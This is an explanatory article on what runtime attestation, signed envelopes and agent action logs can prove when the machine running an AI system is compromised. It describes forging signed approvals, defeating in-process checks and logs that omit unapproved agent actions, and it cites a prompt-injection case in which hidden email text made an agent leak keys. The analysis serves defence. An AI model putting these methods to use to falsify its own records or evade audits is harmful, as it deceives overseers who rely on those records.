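# What runtime attestation can and cannot show about an AI system on a compromised machine

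## What is runtime attestation, and what does an attestation envelope contain?

Runtime attestation is signed evidence about the software and hardware a computer system is running on. The machine takes cryptographic fingerprints of its components and signs them with a key it holds, and another party compares them with the fingerprints that untampered components would produce. The technique is not specific to AI. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a bank that refuses to transact with a machine in an unknown state and a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to devices that pass a check.

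Someone who sends a prompt to a remote server cannot see which model answers, or whether other software on the server copies the conversation. Attestation provides evidence about such things that does not rest entirely on the operator's word. But the evidence comes from the machine being checked. An endpoint is the machine, such as a server, laptop, phone or edge device, that runs the AI system or the user's side of it. On a compromised endpoint, an attacker controls software or hardware that the AI system depends on. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, think reliable attestation without hardware support is probably hopeless, because an operating system under an attacker's control could send a remote checker exactly what a clean one would send. Practical schemes therefore start from a root of trust, a component that everyone has to assume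 behaves correctly because nothing beneath it can check it.

### From power-on to a served request

Suppose a Linux server with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) answers prompts with a language model. The TPM is a security component, on the server's board or inside its processor, that stores measurements and signs reports of them. A measurement is usually a hash, a short number computed from a file. Changing any byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

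When the operator switches the server on, the firmware runs first. It hashes the boot loader (the small program that finds and starts the operating system), sends the hash to the TPM, and only then starts the boot loader. The boot loader does the same to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can do the same to the programs and files above it. Birkholz and colleagues call this handover "staging". No earlier code can measure the first code that runs, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. The TPM only stores the measurements that other components send it and doesn't inspect anything itself.

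Those measurements go into the TPM's platform configuration registers. The firmware's hash of the boot loader goes into register 4, according to the documentation for Dasharo, a firmware distribution. According to the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a list Linux developers keep to avoid conflicts over registers, the boot loader GRUB records the kernel image in register 9 and the kernel's file-measuring module uses register 10. The UAPI Group counts only 24 registers in a typical TPM, so one register has to hold many measurements.

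The model weights are data that the inference program opens last, after the system has booted, so ordinary measured boot does not cover them. Linux can measure them with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a kernel module that hashes selected files when a program opens them, but the operator has to write a policy that selects the weights. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that some operators do not yet do this.

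Suppose this operator does. Before a user's software sends a prompt, a checking service sends the server a challenge, and the TPM signs its register values together with that challenge. The service compares the values with the expected ones and issues a verdict. The user's software sends the prompt only if the verdict is good.

Birkholz and colleagues give the standard names for these parties in RFC 9334, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet standards. The server is the attester, which produces evidence. The checking service is the verifier, which evaluates the evidence. The user's software is the relying party, which acts on the result. An endorser, typically the hardware manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign.

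Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. The server can send its evidence to the verifier, receive a signed result and show that result to any number of users, as a traveller shows a passport. Alternatively, the user's software can receive the evidence and forward it to the verifier, as an employer does when running a background check. One party may also hold several roles. It is convenient for the user's software to do its own verifying. An arrangement in which the server's operator runs the verifier is much less reassuring, because the user must again take the operator's word.

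### How a register keeps a history

Software cannot write a value of its choice into the boot registers, which return to their starting value only when the machine powers down. It can only extend them, and Thomas and colleagues give the rule:

```
new value = hash(old value joined to new measurement)
```

If the server sent all three measurements to one register, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow, the sequence would be:

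```
r0 = 0
r1 = hash(r0 joined to boot loader's measurement)
r2 = hash(r1 joined to kernel's measurement)
r3 = hash(r2 joined to model file's measurement)
```

For example, suppose a toy hash is the remainder after division by 997, and the boot loader, kernel and model file have measurements 412, 085 and 630. The register starts at 000. Joining 000 to 412 gives 000412, whose remainder is 412. Joining 412 to 085 gives 412085, whose remainder is 324. Joining 324 to 630 gives 324630, whose remainder, 605, is the final value.

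Suppose someone changes one byte of the model and its measurement becomes 207. The boot loader and kernel steps give the same results as before, but the last step now takes 324207 as input and gives 182. A verifier that checks for 605 will detect the change. Order also matters. The same three original measurements would have given 637 if the kernel had come before the boot loader. A real TPM uses a function such as SHA-256, whose outputs are 256 bits long. Unlike the toy function, it gives an attacker no practical way to work backwards or to find a substitute file that produces the right value.

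Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of their guide to the TPM, that nobody can remove a measurement from the register, because the calculation runs only one way. If an attacker has replaced the kernel, a clean boot loader records the replacement's hash before running it. Once the bad kernel has control, it can add entries to the register but can't remove its own.

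From the final value alone, the verifier can tell that something differs but not what. The server therefore also keeps a log of the individual measurements, and the verifier recomputes the chain from that log. If the result equals the signed register value, nobody has altered the log. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, a guide to the Linux module, explains that the TPM's signature over register 10 indirectly protects the whole list of file measurements. The log also helps with maintenance. Thomas and colleagues warn that one opaque value for the entire system becomes unmanageable when administrators update components piecemeal, since every update changes it.

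### Quotes, nonces and reference values

A quote is the TPM's signed report of its registers. *TPM2 Quote*, a tutorial for developers, lists its fields: the name of the signing key, the selection of registers, a single digest of their values, clock and restart counters, the firmware version, and a field for data supplied by the caller.

The caller's space holds the nonce, a fresh random value that the verifier sends with each challenge. Without it, an attacker could save a good quote, tamper with the server, and then answer new challenges with the old quote.

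Sokolov ran this exchange on an emulated TPM, with a digest in one register standing in for the model. His simple verifier accepted the quote when the registers held the expected values and the nonce was fresh. When he changed the digest, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched. When he replayed the earlier quote against a new nonce, the freshness check failed. The experiment ran entirely in software on one workstation, with no real model file, so it shows that the protocol works but provides no evidence about the strength of any hardware.

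A nonce shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have collected the underlying values long before it signs them. A server that has been up for three months can return a freshly signed quote covering boot measurements that are three months old. The machine's state can also change just after it signs, and no choice of nonce solves this problem.

The verifier compares the quote with reference values, which are the measurements it expects from untampered components. A component's reference value usually comes from its maker. The comparison can be looser than strict equality. For example, a verifier may accept any of several approved kernels. A match establishes that the server loaded the same bytes that somebody approved, so if the approved kernel had a security hole, the loaded one has it too.

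### The launch measurement of a confidential virtual machine

Many AI services run on rented machines, where the hardware's owner is another concern. A cloud provider's hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines, can normally read and change everything in those machines' memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. A confidential virtual machine is a virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE.

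*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's version works. A small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, holds the memory-encryption keys and never gives them to the hypervisor. It also measures the virtual machine while building it. For each page of initial memory, it hashes a record containing the running digest, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. The result becomes the new running digest. The TPM chains hashes in the same way, but AMD's records include more detail, so the same code at a different address produces a different result. The final digest is the launch measurement.

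In a typical setup, the launch measurement covers the virtual firmware, the kernel, the kernel's command line, the initial ramdisk (a small temporary file system for starting up) and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover disks the machine mounts later or code it downloads. If an inference server's weights are on an ordinary mounted disk, an attacker can replace the entire model without changing the launch measurement, unless the measured code checks the weights.

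Once running, the virtual machine can request an attestation report of about one kilobyte. The request has room for 64 bytes of the machine's own data, which is enough for a nonce. A key that the processor derives from secrets in its own silicon signs the report, and a chain of certificates links that key to AMD. The verifier's work then goes as follows:

1. It receives the report.
2. It reads off the chip's identity and firmware version.
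3. It fetches the matching certificates from AMD.
4. It checks the certificate chain against a copy of AMD's root certificate that it already holds.
5. It checks the signature on the report.
6. It checks the contents, including the launch measurement, the nonce, the minimum firmware version, and whether debugging is off.

Asad and colleagues insist on the last step because a valid signature alone shows only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware, which an attacker can rent. To know the right launch measurement in advance, the deployer must be able to rebuild every component byte for byte, since even a stray timestamp in one binary changes the measurement.

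### Three kinds of evidence under one name

The term "attestation" is used for three kinds of evidence, each suited to different questions: an envelope describing how an artefact was built, a measurement taken at boot or launch, and a repeated measurement of a running system.

A build envelope describes a file. It might record a model file's hash, the build system that produced the file, and the inputs that system used. The envelope is signed once, before deployment, and contains nothing about the machine that later loads the file.

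A boot or launch measurement describes one machine at the moment it started. Thomas and colleagues call mechanisms that take no later measurements "untimely", because a machine may run for a long time between boots and an attack during that time doesn't change the record.

Repeated measurement examines the machine again while it runs. IMA does part of this by hashing files as programs open them, which can detect a replaced program but not a change to a program already in memory. The Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer, which Thomas and colleagues use alongside IMA, re-examines the running kernel, checking the data structures and control flow that an intruder would have to alter to persist. Frequent quotes alone do not amount to repeated measurement, because a verifier that requests a quote of the boot registers every minute gets a new signature each time on the same measurements recorded at boot.

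Strictly, "runtime attestation" means only the repeated kind. More loosely, the term also covers boot and launch measurements, because a running system presents them. Other writers use the word "attestation" much more broadly. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, guidance from the American research institute RAND, applies it to technical assurances about an AI model's performance, fairness and robustness, none of which a hash can establish.

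### Inside an envelope

An attestation envelope, in the broad sense, is a signed wrapper around claims about an artefact, a machine or an action. The in-toto format, which developers use for claims about how software came to be, makes a good example because its layers are easy to see. For a model file, the outer layer looks like this:

```
{
  "payload": "<the statement, in Base64>",
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
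  "signatures": [
    { "keyid": "<which key>", "sig": "<signature>" }
  ]
}
```

The payload contains the claims, encoded in Base64, which represents arbitrary data as plain text. The type specifies how the receiving software should interpret them. *package dsse*, the documentation of a code library for this outer layer, lists the exact input to the signature: a version label, the length of the type, the type, the length of the payload, and the payload. Because the signature covers the type, an attacker cannot take bytes signed as one kind of document and pass them off as another.

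Decoding the payload gives the statement, whose fields in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines:

```
{
  "_type": "<version of the statement format>",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "model-weights",
      "digest": { "sha256": "<hash of the file>" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<what kind of claim this is>",
  "predicate": { <the claim itself> }
}
```

The subject is what the claim is about, and receiving software matches it by its digest. The name is optional, so renaming a different file "model-weights" does not make it match. The predicate holds the claim, such as which build system produced the file.

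Anyone can alter the bytes of such a signed payload, but a recipient who checks the signature will notice. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope*, documentation from a seller of software-distribution tools, overstates this protection when it calls the payload tamper-proof. More importantly, the signature shows which key signed the payload but not whether its claims are true, which is a serious problem once an attacker controls the signing software.

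"Attestation envelope" has no single standard meaning. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing the software supply chain, recommends the in-toto statement inside the outer layer described above, but notes that some cases may need other choices. RFC 9334 leaves data formats to other specifications, and the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a separate wrapper for attestation messages, which had reached draft 23 in late 2025. TPM quotes and SEV-SNP reports each have their own binary layout. A supplier who promises an "attestation envelope" has therefore not said whether the claims inside concern a file, a machine at startup or a running machine.

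### What a valid report proves

For SEV-SNP, Asad and colleagues draw the line precisely. As long as AMD's keys and firmware are sound, a report that passes every check proves that:

- genuine AMD hardware running SEV-SNP generated it;
- the hardware has a specific version of firmware and microcode;
- the virtual machine started from a specific, measured set of bytes;
- the virtual machine supplied specific data with its request, such as the verifier's nonce;
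- a specific party authorised the launch, if the owner used the optional identity block, a signed statement of the expected measurement that the AMD Secure Processor checks before it lets the virtual machine run.

The same report does not prove that:

- the code in the virtual machine is correct or secure, because a measurement identifies code without describing its behaviour;
- the virtual machine is still free of compromise, because the measurement dates from launch;
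- the hypervisor behaves correctly outside the boundary that SEV-SNP enforces;
- no information leaks through side channels, such as the timing of the machine's operations;
- the code does what its vendor claims, because for closed-source software the report establishes only which binary the machine loaded.

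## What does a signed record prove if the software that signs it is compromised?

It proves that someone used the signing key, and very little else. Suppose the server from the earlier example runs an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as sending emails or making payments. The agent's runtime, the software around the model, writes a record of each action and signs it. An attacker who takes over the runtime can produce a false record as follows:

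1. The runtime has access to the signing key, because it needs the key for honest records.
2. The attacker controls the runtime, and so can submit any text for signature.
3. The attacker submits "a manager approved this payment" when no manager did.
4. The key signs that text by the same computation it would apply to a true record.
5. An auditor checks the signature against the public key, and the check passes.

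The auditor's check uses only the public key, the record and the signature. The auditor can't tell from these whether the machine was compromised when it signed the record, so checking more carefully doesn't help. Cryptographers use the term "signing oracle" for a component that signs whatever it receives.

The standard definition of a secure signature scheme doesn't exclude this attack. Under that definition, a scheme is secure if an attacker who can request signatures on any messages still can't produce a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. The false approval is not a forgery in this sense, because the signer did sign it. Careful designs therefore need a separate assumption about the signer. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which sets out a scheme for recording agents' actions through a signing gateway, lists unforgeable signatures and an uncompromised signing root at the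 gateway as separate assumptions. If the gateway runs on the compromised endpoint, the first assumption can hold while the second fails.

### Stealing a key and using it in place

An attacker can copy the signing key, or make the machine sign with it without copying it. Copying is often easy. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) observes that agents' keys commonly sit in plain files, environment variables or container memory, where any process the agent can reach can read them. In one case it cites, instructions hidden in an email made OpenClaw, an agent framework, leak private keys in under five minutes. Someone with a copy can sign from any machine, even after the operator has cleaned the original one.

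A hardware keystore, such as a TPM, a smart card or a hardware security module (a dedicated device for holding keys), prevents attackers from copying the signing key. The device generates the key internally and gives outside software only a handle, a reference number for requesting signatures, so a complete dump of the server's memory wouldn't contain the key. But the device signs any request that arrives through a valid session. Sambrook and Sovio call this a confused-deputy problem, in which a component with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

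This happened to Adobe in 2012. *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012) quotes the company's statement that intruders had reached a build server and used it to request signatures for malicious programs, through the same protocol that served genuine Adobe software. Adobe confirmed that the private key never left its hardware security module, but the malicious programs still carried valid Adobe signatures.

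Hardware does limit how long an intruder can obtain signatures. The intruders could obtain them only while they had access to a machine that was allowed to request them. But the signatures they had already obtained stayed valid, so Adobe had to revoke the certificate, which also affected genuine applications signed under it.

An operator can require software checks before a document reaches the keystore for signing. In Sambrook and Sovio's design, the operator registers the hash of an approved document before the agent reads anything from outside, and the software refuses to send any other document for signing. In 144 trials with three models that follow injected instructions, the full set of checks reduced the attack success rate from 18.1% to zero. When nobody knows the document in advance, a second language model checks whether the request fits the user's intent. Requests with a plausible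 false file name passed this check in all 60 trials, so the design falls back on asking a person. These results apply to an agent misled by text, not to a compromised operating-system kernel, which Sambrook and Sovio exclude from their threat model. An attacker who controls the kernel could presumably bypass the checks and call the keystore directly. A TPM can also refuse to use a key unless the machine booted into an approved state, but that doesn't stop an attacker who compromises the machine after boot.

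### Signed model files

When a publisher signs a model file, a user can verify that the bytes received are the bytes the publisher's key signed. *Sentry* (2025) describes this as protection against tampering in transit. The user must still trust the publisher's machine, because if an attacker altered the weights before the publisher signed them, the signature covers the altered weights. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) points out that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that a rare trigger activates.

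The user may also be running a different file from the one the model's developer signed. People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantised version, often made by a third party, that stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, explain that the developer's signature on the original weights does not determine which quantised file a user should accept. The third party could sign its own file, but someone who had inserted a backdoor could sign theirs just as validly.

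Liu and Tsai favour recomputation as the remedy, which means quantising the signed weights again and comparing hashes. They examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, and found none that recorded enough to repeat the process under their protocol. The files are often reproducible once the missing details are known. In four repositories, Liu and Tsai could reproduce none of the 4-bit files they targeted from the published information alone. After they added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the missing recipe for individual layers, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on ordinary x86 processors. Recomputation would not detect malicious original weights, because the hashes would still match.

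Signing can also cover too little of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes deployments that sign the weights but not the templates that wrap a user's prompt, so an attacker can alter the templates. Signing the whole release and verifying it at inference time would prevent that attack, but only if the software checking the signature has not been compromised. If the check runs on the compromised endpoint, the attacker can skip it and report success.

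### Build provenance

A build envelope also names the build system and the source, a record known as build provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack in which the attackers were inside the build system. They published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a set of web-development libraries on the npm registry, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the AI company Mistral's namespace.

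The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A misconfigured workflow ran their code with the project's privileges, and that code planted altered files in a cache. When TanStack's own release workflow later loaded the cache, the planted code read a short-lived identity token from the build machine's memory. The attackers used this copied credential, which was not a long-term signing key, to obtain signatures and publish packages while the release workflow was still running.

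The resulting provenance was accurate in every field that SLSA lists, including the build service, repository and workflow. A user would naturally but wrongly infer that the package came from TanStack's intended source code. Even a policy of accepting only the expected builder would have let the packages through. Packages appeared during both workflow runs even though the runs ended in failure. This was a clue, but standard provenance tools don't check for it.

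SLSA addresses this with Build Level 3, which requires a platform to isolate builds from one another and keep signing secrets out of their reach. TanStack's provenance reached only Level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its own framework, but its argument is sound within limits. A build that can't access the signing identity can't use it to publish a package with false provenance, but users must then trust the platform. Even a perfectly isolated builder will produce accurate provenance for a bad package if someone slips bad code into the source.

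### Signed records of an agent's actions

An action log describes events, which are harder to check afterwards than files. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, so each entry includes a hash of the one before. The log lists three emails with attachments, and all its signatures and hashes verify, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the same account.

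Zhao proves that this weakness is general. Suppose that in one history the agent sent three approved emails and logged all of them, and in another it also sent an unapproved email and didn't log it. The signed log is identical in both, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict and can never safely conclude that a person approved every email. Giving an outsider a copy of the log's latest hash doesn't change this, because an entry that was never written doesn't affect the hashes.

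The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it may omit actions but never invent them. An attacker on a compromised endpoint can do both, so the log is even weaker evidence there. *Hearsay* (2026) considers an attacker who can omit, invent or alter entries in the record that an agent's own software writes. Zhao reports that a hash-chained log kept by that software flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside it flagged all 28. The number of faults is small, but the hash-chained log's failure is expected, because hash-chaining detects changes to an entry after its creation and these entries were false or missing from the start. In other designs, such as the one in *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives a request signs the record.

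### Sokolov's experiment with a TPM quote

Sokolov tries to strengthen the agent's own record, which he calls an action evidence package, by tying it to a TPM quote. The package lists what the agent did, who authorised it, which inputs and tools it used, and the outcome. He compares the package to an aircraft crew's logbook and the quote to a sealed flight recorder.

The binding uses the field in the quote that holds data from the caller. Software hashes the outcome, combines the hash with the verifier's nonce and passes the result to the TPM, which signs it together with the register values. Besides the good, altered and replayed quotes already described, his run on the emulated TPM included a forged outcome:

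| Case | What the verifier found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good state, fresh nonce | Valid signature, registers as expected | Attested |
| Swapped model measurement | Valid signature, registers differ | Contested |
| Earlier quote replayed | Quote does not match the new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome under a genuine quote | Quote does not match the outcome | Rejected |

The second case is the main gain over a signed log. Sokolov gives a separate verdict on whether the action was authorised, using only the record and the operator's policy. An action can therefore be both authorised and contested if the record satisfies the policy but the platform is not the one the operator described.

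In the fourth case, Sokolov substituted the false outcome after the TPM had signed the true one. The experiment does not include an attack in which someone inside the runtime writes the false outcome first, hashes it and then requests the quote. The TPM signs the caller's data without interpreting it, so if the attacker got in without changing anything that the registers measure, for example through a bug in a running program, the verdict will be "Attested". The TPM is therefore a signing oracle for the caller's field, but not for the registers, whose history the attacker cannot erase.

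Sokolov acknowledges limits beyond the emulated hardware. His verifier checked signatures, freshness and register values but not the manufacturer's endorsements. The action record was synthetic, and he wrote it as authorised from the outset, so the run covered only three of the nine possible pairs of verdicts. Each verdict had only one test: he produced "Expired", for example, by replaying a quote and never by letting a certificate lapse. He treats the match between his verdicts and the terms in the IETF's drafts as provisional.

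He adds that a third party usually cannot reproduce the output of a model that chooses its words partly at random. The attestation quote ties an outcome to a platform state, but rerunning the model cannot confirm that the model on that platform produced it.

### Checks inside the agent's own process

Unlike many designs, Sokolov's at least puts the measurement where the agent's software cannot rewrite it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) simulates agents from different organisations that call on one another. Before an agent's model runs, their attestation check compares the model, a web-search tool and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with approved versions.

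Across five language models, the check raised the share of model-replacement attacks stopped from 0% to 100%, and the share of system-prompt tampering attacks stopped from 27% to 100%. It therefore works well against an attacker who changes the agent's configuration but leaves the checker alone. But the checker runs in the same process as the agent, and it doesn't measure the program's binary, its container or the host. An attacker who controls that process could change the approved values or make the comparison always succeed. The tool check is weaker still, because it identifies the tool by module and function name, so altered code under the same name would presumably pass.

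In the simulation, the check doesn't produce a signed report, but Nguyen and Husain also released a software package in which the calling agent's host signs a report for the receiving organisation. They acknowledge that the receiver cannot detect a false report from a compromised host. The signature shows the receiver which host sent the report, but the receiver still has to assume the report is true.

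Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that a check inside the agent's process shares a failure domain with the agent, so whatever breaks one can break the other. They work for Aurite AI, which builds an external control system, but the objection doesn't depend on their product. In-process checks are still useful against misconfiguration and against attackers who can alter a prompt file but cannot run code.

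### What signed envelopes still catch

Many attacks do not involve the software that signs records. For example, an attacker may replace a model file on a download site or in a company's storage before any server loads it. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks signed claims before a model enters a trusted environment. Their paper presents a design without test results, but matching claims to a file by its digest only requires ordinary hashing. The gate can run on a separate machine, so that a compromise of the server that later runs the model does not affect the result of the gate's check.

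Build provenance also helps against impostors. According to SLSA, even Level 2 stops an attacker who registers a lookalike package, because the attacker cannot produce provenance from a repository they don't control. The TanStack attackers had to break into the real pipeline, which is much harder than uploading a package with a misleading name.

Signed logs reveal later changes to their entries. When Nguyen and Husain changed the identity, model, timestamp, tool or arguments in an entry of their log, verification detected the change at that entry. It did not detect entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. An attacker who can use the signing key could also rebuild the whole chain of entries. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge the same weakness in their own ledger, but note that anyone holding an earlier export would have evidence of the rewrite.

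The timing of copies sent off the machine therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an auditor receives the log every night and an attacker breaks in on Tuesday morning. The attacker cannot change Monday's entries without contradicting the auditor's copy, but can write anything for Tuesday.

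## Can attestation reveal a compromise that came before the first check?

Attestation reveals a compromise that came before the first check if the attacker altered something that an uncompromised component measures, or if hiding the alteration takes extra time or memory that the verifier can observe. Otherwise the compromised machine can return the same evidence as an uncompromised one.

### Why the verifier cannot tell the difference

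Suppose a verifier sends a nonce to a server. If the server is honest, it measures its software, obtains the expected value, and signs that value together with the nonce. Now suppose instead that an attacker took control of the same server last month. The attacker's software skips the measurement, takes the expected value from a clean installation, and signs it with the server's key:

```
honest server:       sign(key, expected value, nonce)
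compromised server:  sign(key, expected value, nonce)
```

The verifier can base its verdict only on the data it receives and the data it already has. Both are the same in the two cases, so it must accept both or reject both. Sending more challenges doesn't help, because the attacker can keep a clean copy of all the software and use it to compute the response a clean machine would give. Thomas and colleagues note that a verifier that rejects every machine never accepts a compromised one, but such a verifier is useless.

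The argument holds only if the attacker can use the signing key, can work out the right answer without the verifier noticing, and controls the software that supplies the answer. A defender has to prevent at least one of these. A TPM can withhold the key from a machine that booted the wrong software. A verifier can set a task that a compromised machine can complete only by taking longer or using more memory than it has. Or the operator can put the measuring component where the attacker cannot reach it.

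### Sealing a key to the boot state

A TPM quote covers only the TPM's registers. The results of a program that inspects the running kernel are ordinary data, and anyone who can use the signing key can sign invented results. Thomas and colleagues therefore sign such results with a key that the TPM will use only when its boot registers hold approved values. Engineers call a key or secret with this restriction "sealed" to the boot state. It works as follows:

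1. The administrator boots the server into a state that they assume is clean, and records the register values.
2. The TPM holds a signing key whose policy lists those values.
3. Outside the TPM, the key exists only in encrypted form, with its policy attached.
4. When a program requests a signature, it hands the encrypted key back to the TPM.
5. The TPM compares its current registers with the policy and signs only if they match.

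In their Linux system, the policy covers five registers. Register 4 records the boot loader, register 7 the firmware's boot security settings, register 8 the kernel's command line, and register 9 the kernel and the initial ramdisk. Register 11 records the main system daemon and two security policies, one for IMA and one for SELinux, a Linux module that restricts which programs can use which files.

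The policy checks how the machine booted but not which program requests a signature. To restrict which program can use the key, Thomas and colleagues encrypt it a second time. A script that runs early in an approved boot has the TPM remove the outer layer of encryption, then saves the still-encrypted key in a file that only the signing program may read. The script then extends register 11 with another value, so the TPM will not remove the outer layer again until the next boot.

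Four kinds of earlier compromise have different effects on this design:

| Compromise | Can the attacker's machine use the key? | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Altered kernel on disk | No | No valid signature |
| Altered firmware beneath the first measurement | Yes, if it sends the expected hashes | Normal evidence |
| Machine already compromised when the administrator recorded its reference values | Yes | Normal evidence |
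| Kernel exploited after a clean boot | Yes | Normal boot values, and possibly a failed check of the running kernel |

Sealing works well against a kernel altered on disk. The alteration changes the value of register 9, so the TPM will not use the key. Thomas and colleagues tested this on an emulated TPM by changing each measured item in turn, and the key was unavailable every time. A missing signature shows the verifier that something is wrong but not what, since a crash or a broken network would have the same result. An ordinary quote, signed with a key that the TPM can use regardless of the register values, would show which register changed.

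A legitimate kernel update has the same effect as an attack. The administrator must issue a key with a new policy and either revoke the old key or let its certificate expire. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall the old kernel with its security holes, and the old key would still produce valid signatures.

### Firmware beneath the first measurement

The TPM stores whatever values it receives, so the first code that sends it a measurement has to report that measurement correctly. In the earlier toy example, the boot loader's measurement was 412 and the kernel's was 085, which brought the register to 324. Suppose an attacker has altered the firmware. The firmware starts a malicious boot loader whose real measurement is 550, but it sends 412 to the TPM. The malicious boot loader then starts a malicious kernel and sends 085. The register again reaches 324, so the TPM releases the key and the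 verifier receives the value it expects from an unaltered boot.

Some machines have an earlier measurement stage. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, describe a boot sequence in which unchangeable code hashes the main firmware before running it. Altered firmware would change a register, and a verifier that checked the register would notice. But this relies on the unchangeable code being sound, which nothing measures. Thomas and colleagues openly accept this limit by assuming that the attacker cannot modify the hardware or the boot firmware, either in the supply chain or after delivery.

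Firmware also runs on components that the main boot sequence may never measure. In The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.13.19* (2019), Virgil Gligor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, says that since about 2008 he and his colleagues have noticed malware in the firmware of device controllers, including network cards. A malicious network card can often read or write the server's main memory directly, without changing any file that the boot loader or kernel hashes.

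### Poisoned reference values

If an administrator seals a key to the state of a compromised machine, the key works only while the compromise remains. Suppose the attacker installed a malicious kernel, with measurement 207, before the administrator's first recorded boot. The toy register ends at 446 instead of 324, and the administrator records 446 as the approved value. From then on the malicious kernel can use the key. If someone later reinstalls the clean kernel, the register returns to 324 and the TPM refuses to sign, just as it would if an attacker had changed an approved kernel.

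The test by Thomas and colleagues began with this kind of recorded boot, "into an assumed secure state". That assumption is reasonable for an experiment on a machine they had just set up, but much less so for an operator who adds attestation to a server that has been on the internet for two years.

Reference values from an independent source avoid the problem for components whose makers publish them, but some measured items have no outside maker. The operator writes the kernel's command line and the security policies, and Linux distributions usually generate the initial ramdisk on the server itself. The operator has to compute the values for these items on a separate, clean machine. Comparing many servers with one another would expose a compromise that affects only a few of them, but not one in the image used to install them all.

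### A kernel exploited after a clean boot

Suppose the server boots correctly at 9:00, an attacker exploits a kernel bug at 9:05, and the verifier sends its first challenge at 9:10. The boot registers still hold the right values because they record the 9:00 boot, so the TPM lets the compromised machine use the key.

In the design by Thomas and colleagues, an attacker in the kernel can also read the encrypted key from the signing program's memory. The attacker cannot decrypt the key, but the TPM identifies the signing program by its possession of the encrypted copy. Even after the kernel is clean again, the attacker can submit that copy from another program on the same server and get signatures. Thomas and colleagues call this way of identifying the program a stopgap. They would prefer the kernel to label each request with the identity of the program making it, so the TPM could check the label,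 but Linux has no standard way to do this.

The verifier can still check the running kernel. When Thomas and colleagues loaded an off-the-shelf malicious kernel module, the next run of their kernel measurer detected it. They also showed that a compromised kernel can disable IMA. The attacker could then replace the measurer with a dummy program that always returns good results. Thomas and colleagues exclude attackers who tailor their methods to the attestation system in this way. Checking the kernel doesn't help against such an attacker, because the compromised machine can use the key and supply the right answer.

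### Making a false answer take longer

Timing-based attestation needs no secret key on the machine. The verifier instead sets a computation that tampering would slow down. Perito and Tsudik describe an early version for small embedded devices, called SWATT:

1. The verifier sends a random seed.
2. The device expands the seed into a long, unpredictable sequence of memory addresses.
3. It reads those addresses in order and mixes each value into a running checksum.
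4. The verifier computes the same checksum from its own copy of the correct memory, and checks both the answer and the time the device took.

Malware that has replaced part of the memory can keep the original bytes elsewhere, but it must then check whether each address is in the altered region and redirect the reads that are. Suppose an uncompromised device takes 1.00 seconds and these checks add 10%. The verifier can set a limit of 1.05 seconds and reject the compromised device, which needs 1.10. The scheme fails if the device forwards the seed to a computer twice as fast, which could run the altered routine in 0.55 seconds, leaving half a second for network delay.

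*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) brought the idea to ordinary PC processors. It checksums a small program, the verification function, rather than all of memory, and that function then checks everything else. The verifier notes the time and sends a nonce, which the function uses to compute a checksum over its own instructions. If the right answer arrives in time, the verifier concludes that the function is unmodified and running undisturbed. The function then hashes a target program, again using the nonce, returns the hash, and starts the program.

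If this works, it reveals a compromise however long ago it happened, because even an attacker who fully controls the operating system when the nonce arrives cannot interfere with the target program without delaying the answer. Seshadri and colleagues used Pioneer to protect a program that repeatedly hashed the Linux kernel's code and unchanging data. The program detected every publicly known rootkit (malware that hides inside the system) for the version of Linux they used.

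The check works only if the attacker has no faster way to compute the checksum, because any time saved can be spent on hiding the changes. To guard against this, Seshadri and colleagues used simple instructions, made each block of code depend on the previous one, and arranged the instructions to leave the processor no idle slots. They acknowledged that proving their code was the fastest possible remained an open problem. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), a more recent proposal for timing-based checks, criticizes both SWATT and Pioneer for the same reason, since neither has a formal lower bound on the work an attacker must do.

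### Attacks on timing-based schemes

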